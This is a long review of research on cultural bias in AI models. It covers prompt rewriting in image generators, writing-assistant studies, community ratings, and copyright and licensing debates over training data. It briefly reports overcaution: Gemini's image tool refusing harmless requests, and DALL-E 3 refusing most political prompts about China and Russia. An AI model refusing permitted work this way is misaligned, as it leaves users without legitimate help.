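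Training a scoring model on local people's ratings seems to help. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) tested how often automated measures scored the image that raters preferred higher in pairs from *CulturalFrames*. CLIPScore matched the raters on 52.6 percent of pairs, barely better than chance. GPT-4o matched them on 72.5 percent, a question-answering measure called VQAScore on 76.8 percent, and Chang and Chen's own model, trained for this purpose, on 83.5 percent. However, they had removed pairs with similar ratings, and only their model was trained on ratings from the same group of people. It may do worse on similarly rated pairs or on countries outside the ten in the dataset.

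### Prompts that change before the picture exists

All these audits score finished pictures, so they cannot separate the image model's biases from those of the language model that rewrites users' prompts in many commercial products. Users typically cannot turn the rewriting off, and the web versions do not show the rewritten prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined the rewriting separately in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*.

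The team wrote 280 short prompts about everyday subjects such as housing, work, religion and celebrations. Each had an English version that named no country and 31 versions that each paired a language with a place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Switzerland appeared in German, French and Italian. The team sent the resulting 8,960 prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4, which all return their rewritten prompts to programmers. The team had planned to test xAI's system too, but xAI stopped returning the rewritten prompts around March 2026.

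The rewriting sometimes added national clichés. GPT-Image put snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag behind a lawyer in Finland. DALL-E 3 placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala in the foreground, and showed someone doing sports in Egypt running along the Nile with pyramids in the background.

Urman and colleagues measured this in two ways. Markedness is how far the rewritten prompt for a place is from the rewritten prompt with no country:

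markedness = 1 − similarity(rewritten prompt with no country, rewritten prompt with the place).

Here the similarity formula compares lists of numbers that represent the two texts' meanings, and a place's score is the average over all its prompts. The important result is which places differ least from the default. High markedness is not a fault in itself, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago.

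The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland had the highest, up to 0.47, with places in the Middle East and North Africa close behind. Language may have contributed to these differences. The default prompts were in English, and GPT-Image returned about half of its rewritten prompts in other languages, which the researchers had to translate back. But language cannot be the whole explanation, because Germany had the third-lowest markedness with prompts in German, below Australia and India with prompts in English.

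### How widely a few words spread

The other measure concerns flattening. The researchers listed the words that a system added to the prompts for each place, removed place names, and identified words that were common for that place but rare for others. They then calculated

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2.

Prevalence is the share of the different added words that are distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of the place's prompts that received at least one of its ten most distinctive words. If 18 percent of the different words added for a country are distinctive and 90 percent of its prompts contain at least one of the top ten, the score is the average of the two, (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54.

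Swiss and Finnish prompts scored highest. Finland reached 0.55 with prompts in Swedish, one of its official languages, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every language and system. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in prompts about unrelated subjects, including politics and advertising. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

These results don't fit a simple division between the West and everyone else. Switzerland and Finland are rich European countries, yet the systems applied the same few words to them more indiscriminately than to China or Ukraine. Markedness follows a more familiar pattern, with the United States and the United Kingdom nearest the default, but flattening seems to depend on something else. Perhaps Switzerland is flattened because much of what people write about it is for tourists, but the study did not test such explanations.

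The ranking also depends on how the formula combines its two parts. Urman and colleagues say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, and that they chose the ordinary average to penalise places with just one of them. But a geometric mean (the square root of prevalence × spread) would penalise an imbalance more. For example, a hypothetical country with a prevalence of 0.40 and a spread of 0.55 ranks as less flattened than the country above on the ordinary average (0.48 against 0.54), but more flattened on the geometric mean (0.47 against 0.40). Swiss and Finnish prompts had low prevalence, between 15 and 22 percent, so their lead might shrink or disappear under a geometric mean. Their high spread, from 77 to 96 percent, does not depend on which average is used.

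Places with low scores could still be stereotyped. Germany's distinctive words included "pretzel", "lederhosen" and "stein", but the systems used them in fewer prompts. Egypt's included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", and Mexico's included "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". The study covered only one sub-Saharan African country, Cameroon, and none in Southeast Asia.

### Testing the rewriting itself

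To test whether stereotyped text causes stereotyped pictures or only accompanies them, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. A vision-language model described each picture, and the researchers measured flattening in the descriptions.

| Place | SDXL, original → rewritten | Flux, original → rewritten |
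|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 → 1.02 | 1.01 → 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 → 0.96 | 0.85 → 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.63 → 0.64 |
| Average | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.98 |

These scores add prevalence and spread without halving the sum, so some exceed 1 and they are not comparable with the earlier scores. Flattening rose in every case, but the United Kingdom accounts for about half of the total increase in SDXL and 80 percent in Flux. With only four places to compare, the researchers did not test whether the average increase was statistically significant.

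The evidence from individual details is stronger. Union Jacks appeared in the descriptions of about 12 percent of Flux's British pictures with the original prompts and 40 percent with the rewritten ones. The share of its Australian pictures with deserts rose from zero to 14 percent. The same image model produced both sets, so its biases cannot explain these changes. The rewritten prompts were also more detailed, and the test included no rewrites that added detail but avoided national symbols. It therefore measures the effect of this rewriting, not of longer prompts in general.

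The main test covered only English prompts for four English-speaking places and only one rewriting system, which used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. A follow-up on Switzerland separated the effects of language and rewriting. Changing only the language of the prompt added mostly unrelated details such as billboards and stovetops, while rewriting an English prompt added lederhosen and fondue. Nobody has run the same test for Finland, Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

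Rewriting a prompt can also improve the picture. Nayak and colleagues took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each of their ten countries and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to add the objects, family roles and settings that raters had often found missing. The average automatic score for Flux's pictures rose from 7.3 to 8.4. Some of this gain would probably have appeared on a second attempt anyway, because the prompts were chosen for their low scores, and no local people rated the new pictures. Still, a rewriter can add details the image model tended to omit, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding, though it can also add unrequested ones, such as snow at a Finnish law office.

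Safety filters also affect which pictures users can get. In tests by Urman and colleagues, DALL-E 3 refused 72 percent of the political prompts about China and 50 percent of those about Russia, but under 17 percent of those about English-speaking countries. Google's Imagen 3 blocked 290 of the 983 prompts in *CulturalFrames*, mainly because of rules against depicting children. Such rules make family life hard to portray, even for a model trained on many family photographs.

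### Google's withdrawal of Gemini's pictures of people

Developers can also add variety at this stage, as Google did in February 2024, when it gave its Gemini chatbot an image generator built on the model Imagen 2. Users soon noticed historical errors. MobileSyrup (2024), a technology news site, reported that requests for German soldiers of the Nazi era produced a racially diverse group and requests for the American Founding Fathers produced people who were not white. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described pictures that often downplayed or ignored white people. On 22 February, about three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

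The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users are all over the world, and those who ask for football players, for example, probably don't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

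Raghavan did not say whether the tuning consisted of hidden instructions, rewritten prompts or further training. In any case, the variety came from a general rule about the output, applied on top of an existing image model. Imagen 2's training data almost certainly included pictures of the Founding Fathers, but the rule overrode what the model had learned from them. Changing a default this way can therefore make the results less accurate if the rule is applied regardless of context.

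Images can also vary people's appearance without varying the culture they show. When Urman and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for "a family", the rewritten prompt described an East Asian mother, a white father and three children, one Black, one South Asian and one Middle Eastern. They were having a picnic that could be from an American advertisement, with sandwiches and lemonade on a checked blanket in a park.

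The narrow default has persisted in newer models. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 overwhelmingly drew white, light-skinned people when the prompt did not specify anyone's race.

Which part of a product introduces the bias matters for OpenAI's claim about varied data. More varied pictures cannot stop a language model from adding snow when it rewrites a prompt, and a better image model would still draw the snow. More varied text might help if the language model learned such associations from its training corpus, but changing its instructions might also help. Running the original prompts through the image model alone helps show which part introduces the bias. The open models drew bindis and dhotis in Indian scenes without any rewriting, so more varied pictures of India might reduce that stereotype. Rain and telephone boxes appeared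 in Flux's British scenes only after rewriting, so more photographs of Britain would not remove them.

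## Studies of people who use or judge the models

The effect of cultural bias depends partly on whether people copy a model's biased output, correct it or ignore it. The studies that measure this are mostly small, and none varies a model's training data. They can therefore show whether a model's bias affects people, but not whether a more varied corpus would change that bias.

### Writing with a Western default

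Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and had always lived in their own country. The researchers randomly assigned them to write alone or with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared in grey, up to ten words at a time. Writers could accept a suggestion by pressing the tab key.

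The instructions to GPT-4o named no country. Its first suggestions to Indian writers were always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for a festival, but it adapted once the writer typed something Indian. It had evidently learned about India but started from a Western default, as models did in the survey and image studies.

| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, writing alone | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
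| Average time per text, with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |

The paper concludes that Americans benefited more, but the times don't support this. Indians' average time fell by 35 percent and Americans' by 30 percent, and the difference between the two savings was within the range of chance. The conclusion depends on another measure:

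productivity per suggestion = (words written / seconds taken) / suggestions accepted.

Indians scored lower on this measure, but it divides a person's total writing speed, not just the speed gained from suggestions, by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people each write 100 words in 200 seconds, and one accepts two suggestions while the other accepts five, they score 0.25 and 0.10 although they were equally fast. A group that accepts more suggestions will therefore tend to score lower, however useful the suggestions are.

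Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to edit suggestions more often than Americans did, in 63.5 percent of texts compared with 59.4 percent. They tested this difference on 100 random resamples of the same texts, which makes a small gap look far more certain than it is.

The evidence on writing style is stronger. The researchers compared texts on the same subject, using the same kind of similarity score as the studies of models' answers. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 when people wrote alone to 0.54 when they had suggestions. Texts also became more alike within each country, so part of this increase reflects texts becoming more alike in general.

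To see whether each group's writing had moved towards the other's, the researchers compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. Suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to Americans' unassisted writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' closer to Indians' by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the paper reports no test of whether they differ. Indians also used more of the suggested text, which could explain a larger shift.

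In another test, software correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6 percent of unassisted texts and 83.5 percent of assisted ones. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, barely better than always guessing the larger group. People have little reason to mention dishes or festivals in an email to a boss, so the suggestions probably changed how they wrote as well as what they wrote about. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain this, because errors did not fall more in Indian texts than in American ones.

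Two descriptions of Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, illustrate the change. One Indian who wrote alone described lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows and, with the family, the goddess Lakshmi. Another, who accepted many suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but wrote mostly about family gatherings, gifts, new clothes and "joyous celebrations". A participant writing about biryani without suggestions gave the regional style and the pickle and chutney served with it, while one writing with suggestions praised its "rich flavors". The researchers chose these examples and did not report how often such details disappeared.

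Participants' choice of subject changed little. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose Christmas as their favourite festival, compared with five of the 36 who had suggestions. Sushi appeared in none of the Indian texts written alone and in three of those written with suggestions. With numbers this small, these differences could be due to chance.

### Later experiments

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same tasks for 149 Indians and Americans, again with GPT-4o. Indians relied on suggestions for 44 percent of their text, compared with 18 percent for Americans, but the two groups edited suggestions about equally often. Every participant had suggestions, so the study could not test again whether suggestions make Indian writing more American.

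The study mainly tested a warning. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to survey questions about values. Those who saw only the chart took 24 percent of their text from suggestions, compared with 36 percent for those who saw no chart, and their texts were less alike. Two other groups first answered the same questions themselves. Their reliance on suggestions was not significantly lower, and their texts were slightly more alike than those of people who saw no chart. A warning may help, but its effect seems to depend on how the developer presents it.

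A larger experiment tested whether the influence also runs in the other direction. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) analysed emails that 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote in their own languages. Each person wrote three emails to an imagined boss, such as a request for leave or a refusal of a task. They wrote the first without AI. For the other two, they could start from AI drafts, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and other signs of indirectness per 100 words.

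Without AI, Japanese participants wrote less directly than Americans. The direct AI draft lowered Japanese participants' scores by 3.7 points, while the indirect one changed them by only 0.2. Americans' scores rose by 4.9 points with the indirect draft and fell by 0.5 with the direct one. Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with a writer's culture. But on average, between 87 and 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the drafts. People who submit a draft almost unchanged take on its style, so a draft further from their usual style will shift their writing more, even if it is no more persuasive.

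The experiment probably overstates the effect in ordinary use. For each situation, the researchers chose the most and least indirect of six drafts, and they excluded people who had not asked for both drafts, including 36 percent of the Americans. Drafts that models wrote from Japanese prompts were also less direct than those from English prompts, so a Japanese user's assistant may already be closer to Japanese style. Still, the results suggest that people will largely accept whatever style a model offers, Western or not. If more varied training data changed a model's default style, its users' writing would probably change too.

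### Whether writing is converging outside the laboratory

If many people accept similar suggestions, writing across whole websites should become more alike. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found no sign of this in two places where the usual measure had suggested it. One was Liu's finding that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while liberals' comments had changed far less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81 percent of the difference between the two groups remained. The measure had mostly reflected changes in comment length, and the difference disappeared when they compared only comments of similar length.

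They found the same problem in 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Answers on two large technical sites seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT appeared, but the answers had also become longer, and correcting for length removed the effect.

This criticism applies less to the experiment with Indian and American writers, which used a different kind of similarity software and compared texts of similar length. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies and rated none with that design as at risk. Their own results don't contradict the experiment, because Liu and Shu did not compare countries or identify who had used AI. But their results do show that an effect in a short writing task may not be visible across a whole website.

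### Judging pictures of one's own country

*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) involved 59 people from 19 countries, most of whom did not rate pictures. In the first stage, 34 people discussed how to judge whether an image generator represents a culture well. The team had planned a standard checklist, but participants warned against a universal test and argued that communities should judge pictures of themselves. A Rohingya participant from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform without getting a recognisable picture of Rohingya people.

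Members of the research team and 16 other people then worked in groups of three or four to rate 312 pictures of their own countries. The eight countries were Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. The prompts covered subjects such as breakfast, birthdays and families. Raters wrote down what they expected before seeing the pictures, and each group discussed its ratings afterwards.

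Raters saw stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning, but reactions differed widely between groups. Ugandan raters found 60 percent of their pictures demeaning and objected to thatched huts, which one rater feared would put off tourists. Swiss raters saw stereotypes in every picture but found none demeaning, because Switzerland promotes the same idealised image to attract tourists. An automatic audit that only counted stereotypes would miss this difference.

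People from the same country also disagreed. A German-speaking Swiss rater recognised the lederhosen in one picture as Bavarian and gave the picture the lowest score for coherence, while two French-speaking raters gave it 4 and 5 out of 5. The only woman in the Nigerian group, who was also its only member living in Nigeria, found a picture of a Nigerian demeaning, while the two men did not. The youngest South Korean rater objected to a woman's double eyelids as a harmful beauty standard, but two 57-year-olds saw nothing demeaning in the picture. Average agreement ranged from −0.06 in the Nigerian group, slightly worse than chance, to 0.53 in the Pakistani group.

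Kiden and colleagues suggest that age, gender and place of residence explain some of these differences, but the groups are too small to separate these causes from individual taste. The researchers also used convenience sampling to recruit the outside raters, and some of the team already believed that the risks of image generators outweigh their benefits. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how people can disagree than of how often Ugandan or Swiss people would object.

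People with local knowledge can also notice omissions that outsiders would miss. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 22 public-school educators in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian culture. The paper gives the example of ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook, in which tensions grew and his visit "ended tragically" with his death. The account leaves out his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. The educators wanted tools that would trace an answer's sources and show whether it reflected a Western or a Native Hawaiian perspective.

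### Where users notice the problem

For *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), the AI company Cohere surveyed users about their own experience and received 81 responses from more than 22 countries. When asked which tasks they would use AI for more if it understood their culture better, respondents most often named creative writing, translation and writing messages. They also mentioned local information, legal and government matters, and medical questions.

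Among respondents whose main language was not English, 89.5 percent had switched to another language, usually English, when using AI, mainly because they expected better answers. Of all respondents, 38 percent rated AI's understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10, and 63 percent said it had violated their cultural norms at least once. Cohere also reports that 67 percent moderately to strongly agreed that AI would marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes, but that figure includes everyone who chose the midpoint of the five-point scale.

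Some complaints have different causes. An Egyptian asked in English for the average cost of a wedding and got figures that did not fit Egypt. The question named no country, so the model may have had the right information but defaulted to another country. A speaker of Kajkavian, a Croatian dialect, could not find out whether tram 11 was running, although questions about a Toronto line worked even when they used the line's nicknames. A larger corpus might help a model understand the dialect, but it would not include information about today's tram service.

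The survey shows where some users want improvement, but not how common these problems are. Cohere recruited volunteers through social media and research communities. Half worked in technology or engineering, and 85 percent used AI at least daily. People with a complaint may have been more likely to answer, and those who had given up on AI were probably missing. Respondents did not have to say which model they used. Cultural questions seem to be common, since Sahu and colleagues, using a broad definition, found cultural content in about a quarter of everyday conversations with AI.

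### When users prefer a general style

A shift away from local style can sometimes be useful. In the Cohere survey, 63 percent chose at least 3 out of 5 when asked whether they use AI to understand other cultures. Someone who has never heard of Diwali may learn more from a general description than from one that assumes the reader knows the rituals. An Indian writing for American colleagues might also prefer the general description. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask participants to write for such readers, or ask whether they were happy with what they had written, so the results show that their style changed but not whether they regretted it.

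People may also want an assistant to write more formally than they do. For *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several English dialects compared two versions of a reply, one in a user's colloquial style and one in a plainer style meant for an assistant. They preferred the plainer one about 81 percent of the time and the colloquial one about 4 percent. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans, who strongly preferred mainstream American English from AI in formal settings but were more open to dialect in casual ones. The paper also warns that some AI systems are prejudiced against dialect speakers, so a preference for the mainstream variety may partly reflect how others treat dialect.

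These preferences concern formality and dialect. People who want a formal reply may still want it to follow their own country's conventions, and models don't always do this. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that models asked to write in English mostly used American English. Asking for British English usually helped, but about 30 percent of one model's answers to informal questions were still classed as American.

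## The argument over licensing and payment

Most of the text and pictures in a training corpus are under copyright, which lets authors and publishers control copying, and training a model requires copying them. In the United States, many developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts decide each case by weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Copyright owners argue that developers need a licence, which they usually have to pay for. People on both sides say their position would give models more varied training material.

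### The case for free access

The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018) that copyright pushes developers towards "biased, low-friction data". Others have since added to her argument.

1. If developers need permission to copy, they will use material that carries little legal risk or that a large owner can license in bulk.
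2. Such material represents fewer kinds of people than published work as a whole.
3. A model trained on less varied material reflects fewer cultures.
4. A permission requirement therefore makes models less diverse.

One of Levendowski's examples is a set of 1.6 million emails between employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed amid a fraud investigation. Researchers often trained software on them because a regulator had put them online and the writers were unlikely to sue. Another is work whose copyright has expired. When she wrote, that mostly meant work from before 1923, when published authors were richer, whiter and more Western than they are now. (The American cut-off has since moved forward a year each January.) Wikipedia is free to reuse, but it had an article of nearly 4,000 words on one American football player and none on Stanleyetta Titus, one of the first women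 admitted to the New York bar.

Others have made similar arguments. The legal scholars Lemley and Casey wrote in *Fair Learning* (2020) that broad access to training data would make AI fairer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *AI And Copyright*, an essay on Techdirt, that only companies with large collections of their own, or the money to license others', could meet a licensing requirement. It expects this to narrow the range of expression in training data. The Library Copyright Alliance, which represents American library associations, also regards training as generally fair use.

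The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, made the version of this argument that bears most directly on culture. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a U.S. Copyright Office report that drew on more than 10,000 public comments, quotes its submission. CCIA wrote that a developer might get songwriters' permission through existing groups, but that people who write in less common languages or belong to subcultures are far less likely to have an organisation to ask. It predicted that developers would deal mainly with the largest owners and end up with an "undiversified dataset". Meta similarly argued that nobody could trace the people who wrote casual text such as online reviews. Losing this text would matter because everyday language is already scarce in training corpora.

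The third step, from varied material to a varied model, is the weakest. Levendowski's own opening example is word2vec, a Google tool that learned the meanings of words from news articles. It related "man" to "computer programmer" in the way that it related "woman" to "homemaker". The articles came from Google News, for which Google had licensed material from several news agencies, so using professional, copyrighted writing did not prevent bias. Levendowski concedes that copyrighted works are biased too, but thinks developers could use them to dilute the skewed material and fill particular gaps. The research company Fast Forward Labs (2017), in *bias mitigation using the copyright doctrine of fair use*, found her legal analysis persuasive but doubted that recent textbooks would be any less biased than Wikipedia. It concluded that fair use might reduce bias but was very unlikely to fix it.

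Most of Levendowski's examples concern gender and race, but the image experiments at Google and Meta support her argument for places too. Models trained on worldwide web data recognised more of the world's landmarks than models trained on English data alone. The worldwide data came from billions of pages, and developers could hardly have negotiated with the owner of each one.

On the other hand, developers have already had something close to free access. According to *Unfair Learning* (Atkinson, 2025), the trillions of tokens used to train the most capable models come mostly from public web pages, and developers often copied them without authorisation. Models trained this way still default to Western values, though a permission requirement might make the problem worse.

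### The case for licensing

The opposing argument starts from what a crawler cannot reach.

1. Scraping, or copying pages automatically from the web, collects only what is already online.
2. It gives communities no reason to supply more and no say in how developers use what they have supplied.
3. Payment would fund new material, and the people who supplied it could describe it properly.
4. Licensing therefore leads to more diverse models than free copying does.

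Rights holders mostly make economic arguments. The Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents copyright owners, writes in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* that licensing gives developers reliable, professionally produced content, and warns that copying without payment would leave less money to invest in new authors and bands. The National Writers Union told the U.S. Copyright Office that a permission requirement would create opportunities for writers to produce new content specifically for training.

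Indigenous data advocates put more weight on control. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's CARE principles, published in 2019, call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. UNESCO convened an independent expert group on AI and culture, which has also supported fair pay for the people whose work trains AI.

Atkinson reaches a similar conclusion on grounds of fairness. He argues that if a company may copy novels and films to train a commercial model, a person who wants to learn from them has at least as good a claim to free copies. He would be more lenient towards non-profit research. His argument is about who deserves an exemption, so it could be correct even if licensing did nothing for cultural diversity.

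Scraping misses whatever is not online, but this does not show that developers should pay for what is online. A company could copy the public web freely and also hire people to record Yoruba wedding songs. Fair use does not give it access to a song that nobody has recorded, so it would have to reach an agreement with the singers whatever the courts decide about web pages. The two arguments conflict mainly over recordings that later end up online. If anyone may copy them, a second developer can use them for nothing, and the first has less reason to pay for them.

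Little direct evidence supports the claim that payment produces new material. The Copyright Alliance names developers, such as Bria and Moonvalley, that have made licensing deals. These deals show that some companies will pay, but not that the money reaches writers or photographers whom existing corpora underrepresent. Much of the web also comes from people who never expected payment. Licensing fees could keep a regional newspaper open, but are unlikely to change how many restaurant reviews people write in Tagalog.

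Community control over data can also reduce the diversity of training data. A community with authority over its data may refuse to supply any, and a model trained without it will have less information about that community. Many Indigenous advocates accept this because their aim is self-determination rather than a better-informed model. Copyright also serves them poorly. A traditional story may have no identifiable author or be too old for copyright, in which case even a strict licensing rule would let developers copy it for free.

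### What payment by volume would do

The effect of payment depends heavily on how the money is divided. Suppose developers pay $100 million into a fund that divides it according to how many pages each language contributes. The table uses the language shares of DeepMind's 100 billion picture-caption pairs.

| Language | Share of pages | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4% | $35.4 million |
| Japanese | 8.8% | $8.8 million |
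| Spanish | 8.2% | $8.2 million |
| Telugu | 0.036% | $36,000 |
| Māori | 0.001% | $1,000 |

Every page earns a tenth of a cent, so the payments repeat the imbalance in the corpus. If owners spent the money on new material, English speakers would have 35,400 times as much to spend as Māori speakers. A fund that pays by the page also rewards whoever can produce pages most cheaply, including people who generate them with AI.

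The fund could use a different formula. In general, a language's payment could be

payment = fund × sᵃ / (sum of sᵃ over all languages),

where s is the language's share of the pages and a is a number the fund chooses. With a = 1, this is payment by volume. With a = 0, every language gets the same amount. With a = 0.5, which means paying by the square root of the share, English would receive about 31 times as much as Telugu instead of 983 times, and 188 times as much as Māori instead of 35,400 times. English-language publishers, who supply most of the valuable material, would probably object.

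Commissioning avoids the problem because the buyer starts by identifying what is missing. If the fund set aside $1 million for new Māori writing and paid 50 cents a word, it would get two million words, or about 20 books. At the same rate, the $1,000 from payment by volume would buy 2,000 words. Two million words is far too little to pretrain a language model, but it could provide thousands of examples for fine-tuning or a good test of cultural knowledge.

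In an open market, payment would not necessarily depend on volume either. Some companies pay more for material that is recent, well edited or hard to find, and the U.S. Copyright Office cites Apple as saying that it gave licensed data extra weight partly because the data was diverse. But scarcity raises the price only if there are buyers, and a developer with few paying customers who speak Māori has little commercial reason to bid for Māori text.

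### The objection that payments are tiny

Slater (2025), a former head of information policy at Google, argues in *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* that individual creators would get almost nothing from licensing. His example is the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on more than 2 billion images. Stability AI, which commercialised it, was worth about $1 billion when the model became well known. If the company had sold everything it owned and given the money to the images' owners, they would have received a single payment of 50 cents per image. Slater expects most licensing money to go to companies that control large collections, such as Disney, Getty, Universal Music, Google and Meta.

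Hugging Face similarly told the U.S. Copyright Office that large licensing deals could be the "worst of both worlds", too expensive for small developers but worth very little to each creator.

Slater's calculation assumes that every image is worth the same and that owners are paid once. The Copyright Alliance and the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, answer that small sums add up over time, as they do in music streaming. Such payments would help a photo agency with millions of pictures much more than a photographer with 200, whose share in Slater's example would be $100.

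A better reply is to pool the money. Sending a tenth of a cent to the owner of each of 36 million Telugu pages would cost more than the payments were worth, but the combined $36,000 could pay for some recording or translation. Collective management organisations, which license works on behalf of many owners, already handle large numbers of small payments in music. The News/Media Alliance told the Copyright Office that collective licensing could bring in smaller publishers. However, pooling does not help much if the pool is tiny. Māori would still have only $1,000, so a collective fund would also need to set money aside for scarce languages.

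### Norway's test of copyrighted text

The National Library of Norway and two universities measured what a language model gains from copyrighted books and newspapers. In late 2023, organisations of Norwegian rights holders demanded compensation if developers used their works for training. The culture ministry then asked the library to gather evidence for a possible payment scheme. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the experiment, known as Mímir.

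The team built two corpora and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each, using the same number of training steps. The base corpus had 40 billion words from the web, Wikipedia, public documents, computer code and older books. The extended corpus had 82 billion words, including about 26 billion from copyrighted books and newspapers. It also had more text in foreign languages, because the team kept the same balance between languages. The first model went through its corpus about three times and the second about twice.

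The team also gave copies of the finished base model further training on particular kinds of copyrighted text. The table shows how the average score across Norwegian-language tasks changed.

| Copyrighted material | Change from the base model |
|---|---|
| All of it (extended corpus) | +6.7% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction | −1.4% |

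All but the first of these models had about 16 percent more training than the base model, which may explain some of their gains. The extra training cannot explain why newspapers helped and fiction did not, because the newspaper and fiction models had the same amount of it.

The 28 tasks mostly tested language skills such as translation, summarising and grammar. The tasks closest to cultural knowledge were world-knowledge questions, some of them from quizzes by Norway's public broadcaster. The extended model beat the base model on these too. But when the team started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mostly on English text, the version without the copyrighted material ranked higher on world knowledge, and the two versions differed very little overall.

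De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the total amount of text may matter more than who owns it, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have included similar material. Either way, the experiment gives moderate support to the claim that requiring permission would weaken models in a smaller language, at least for developers who train models from scratch. It is weaker evidence about cultural diversity. Norwegian is also unusually well documented. The National Library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the country's newspapers, and few low-resource languages have a similar collection.

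The fiction result shows a risk in paying for material according to its measured benefit. A scheme based on these scores would pay newspapers but not novelists, although novels record much of how people in a country talk and think. The tests did not cover creative writing or plot comprehension, and the researchers call for new tests that do. Adding fiction did make the model's writing more varied.

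Fine-tuning on only about 5,000 examples narrowed the gap between the base and extended models. Research assistants had prepared the examples, which included questions about Norwegian culture. This suggests that a small amount of commissioned material can make up for some of what a corpus lacks, although the team did not test the cultural examples separately.

Some rights holders reconsidered their permission after seeing the results. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text that it had expected to be free to use, then trained a new model for public release. The new model performed about as well as the base model.

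### Models that respect refusals

A developer can also use the public web but leave out sites whose owners object. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss family of language models, also called Apertus, that was trained this way. The team checked each website's robots.txt, a file that tells automatic crawlers which pages to leave alone. If a site had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, the team also removed its pages from older crawls. The training data came to 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of it in languages other than English.

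The table compares the base models with others on tests of regional knowledge. SwitzerlandQA, the team's own test, covers Swiss regional knowledge in five languages. All figures are percentages.

| Model | INCLUDE | CulturalBench | BLEnD | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 54.8 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 48.8 | 43.1 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 52.5 |
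| Apertus-70B | 57.0 | 58.1 | 75.0 | 60.2 |
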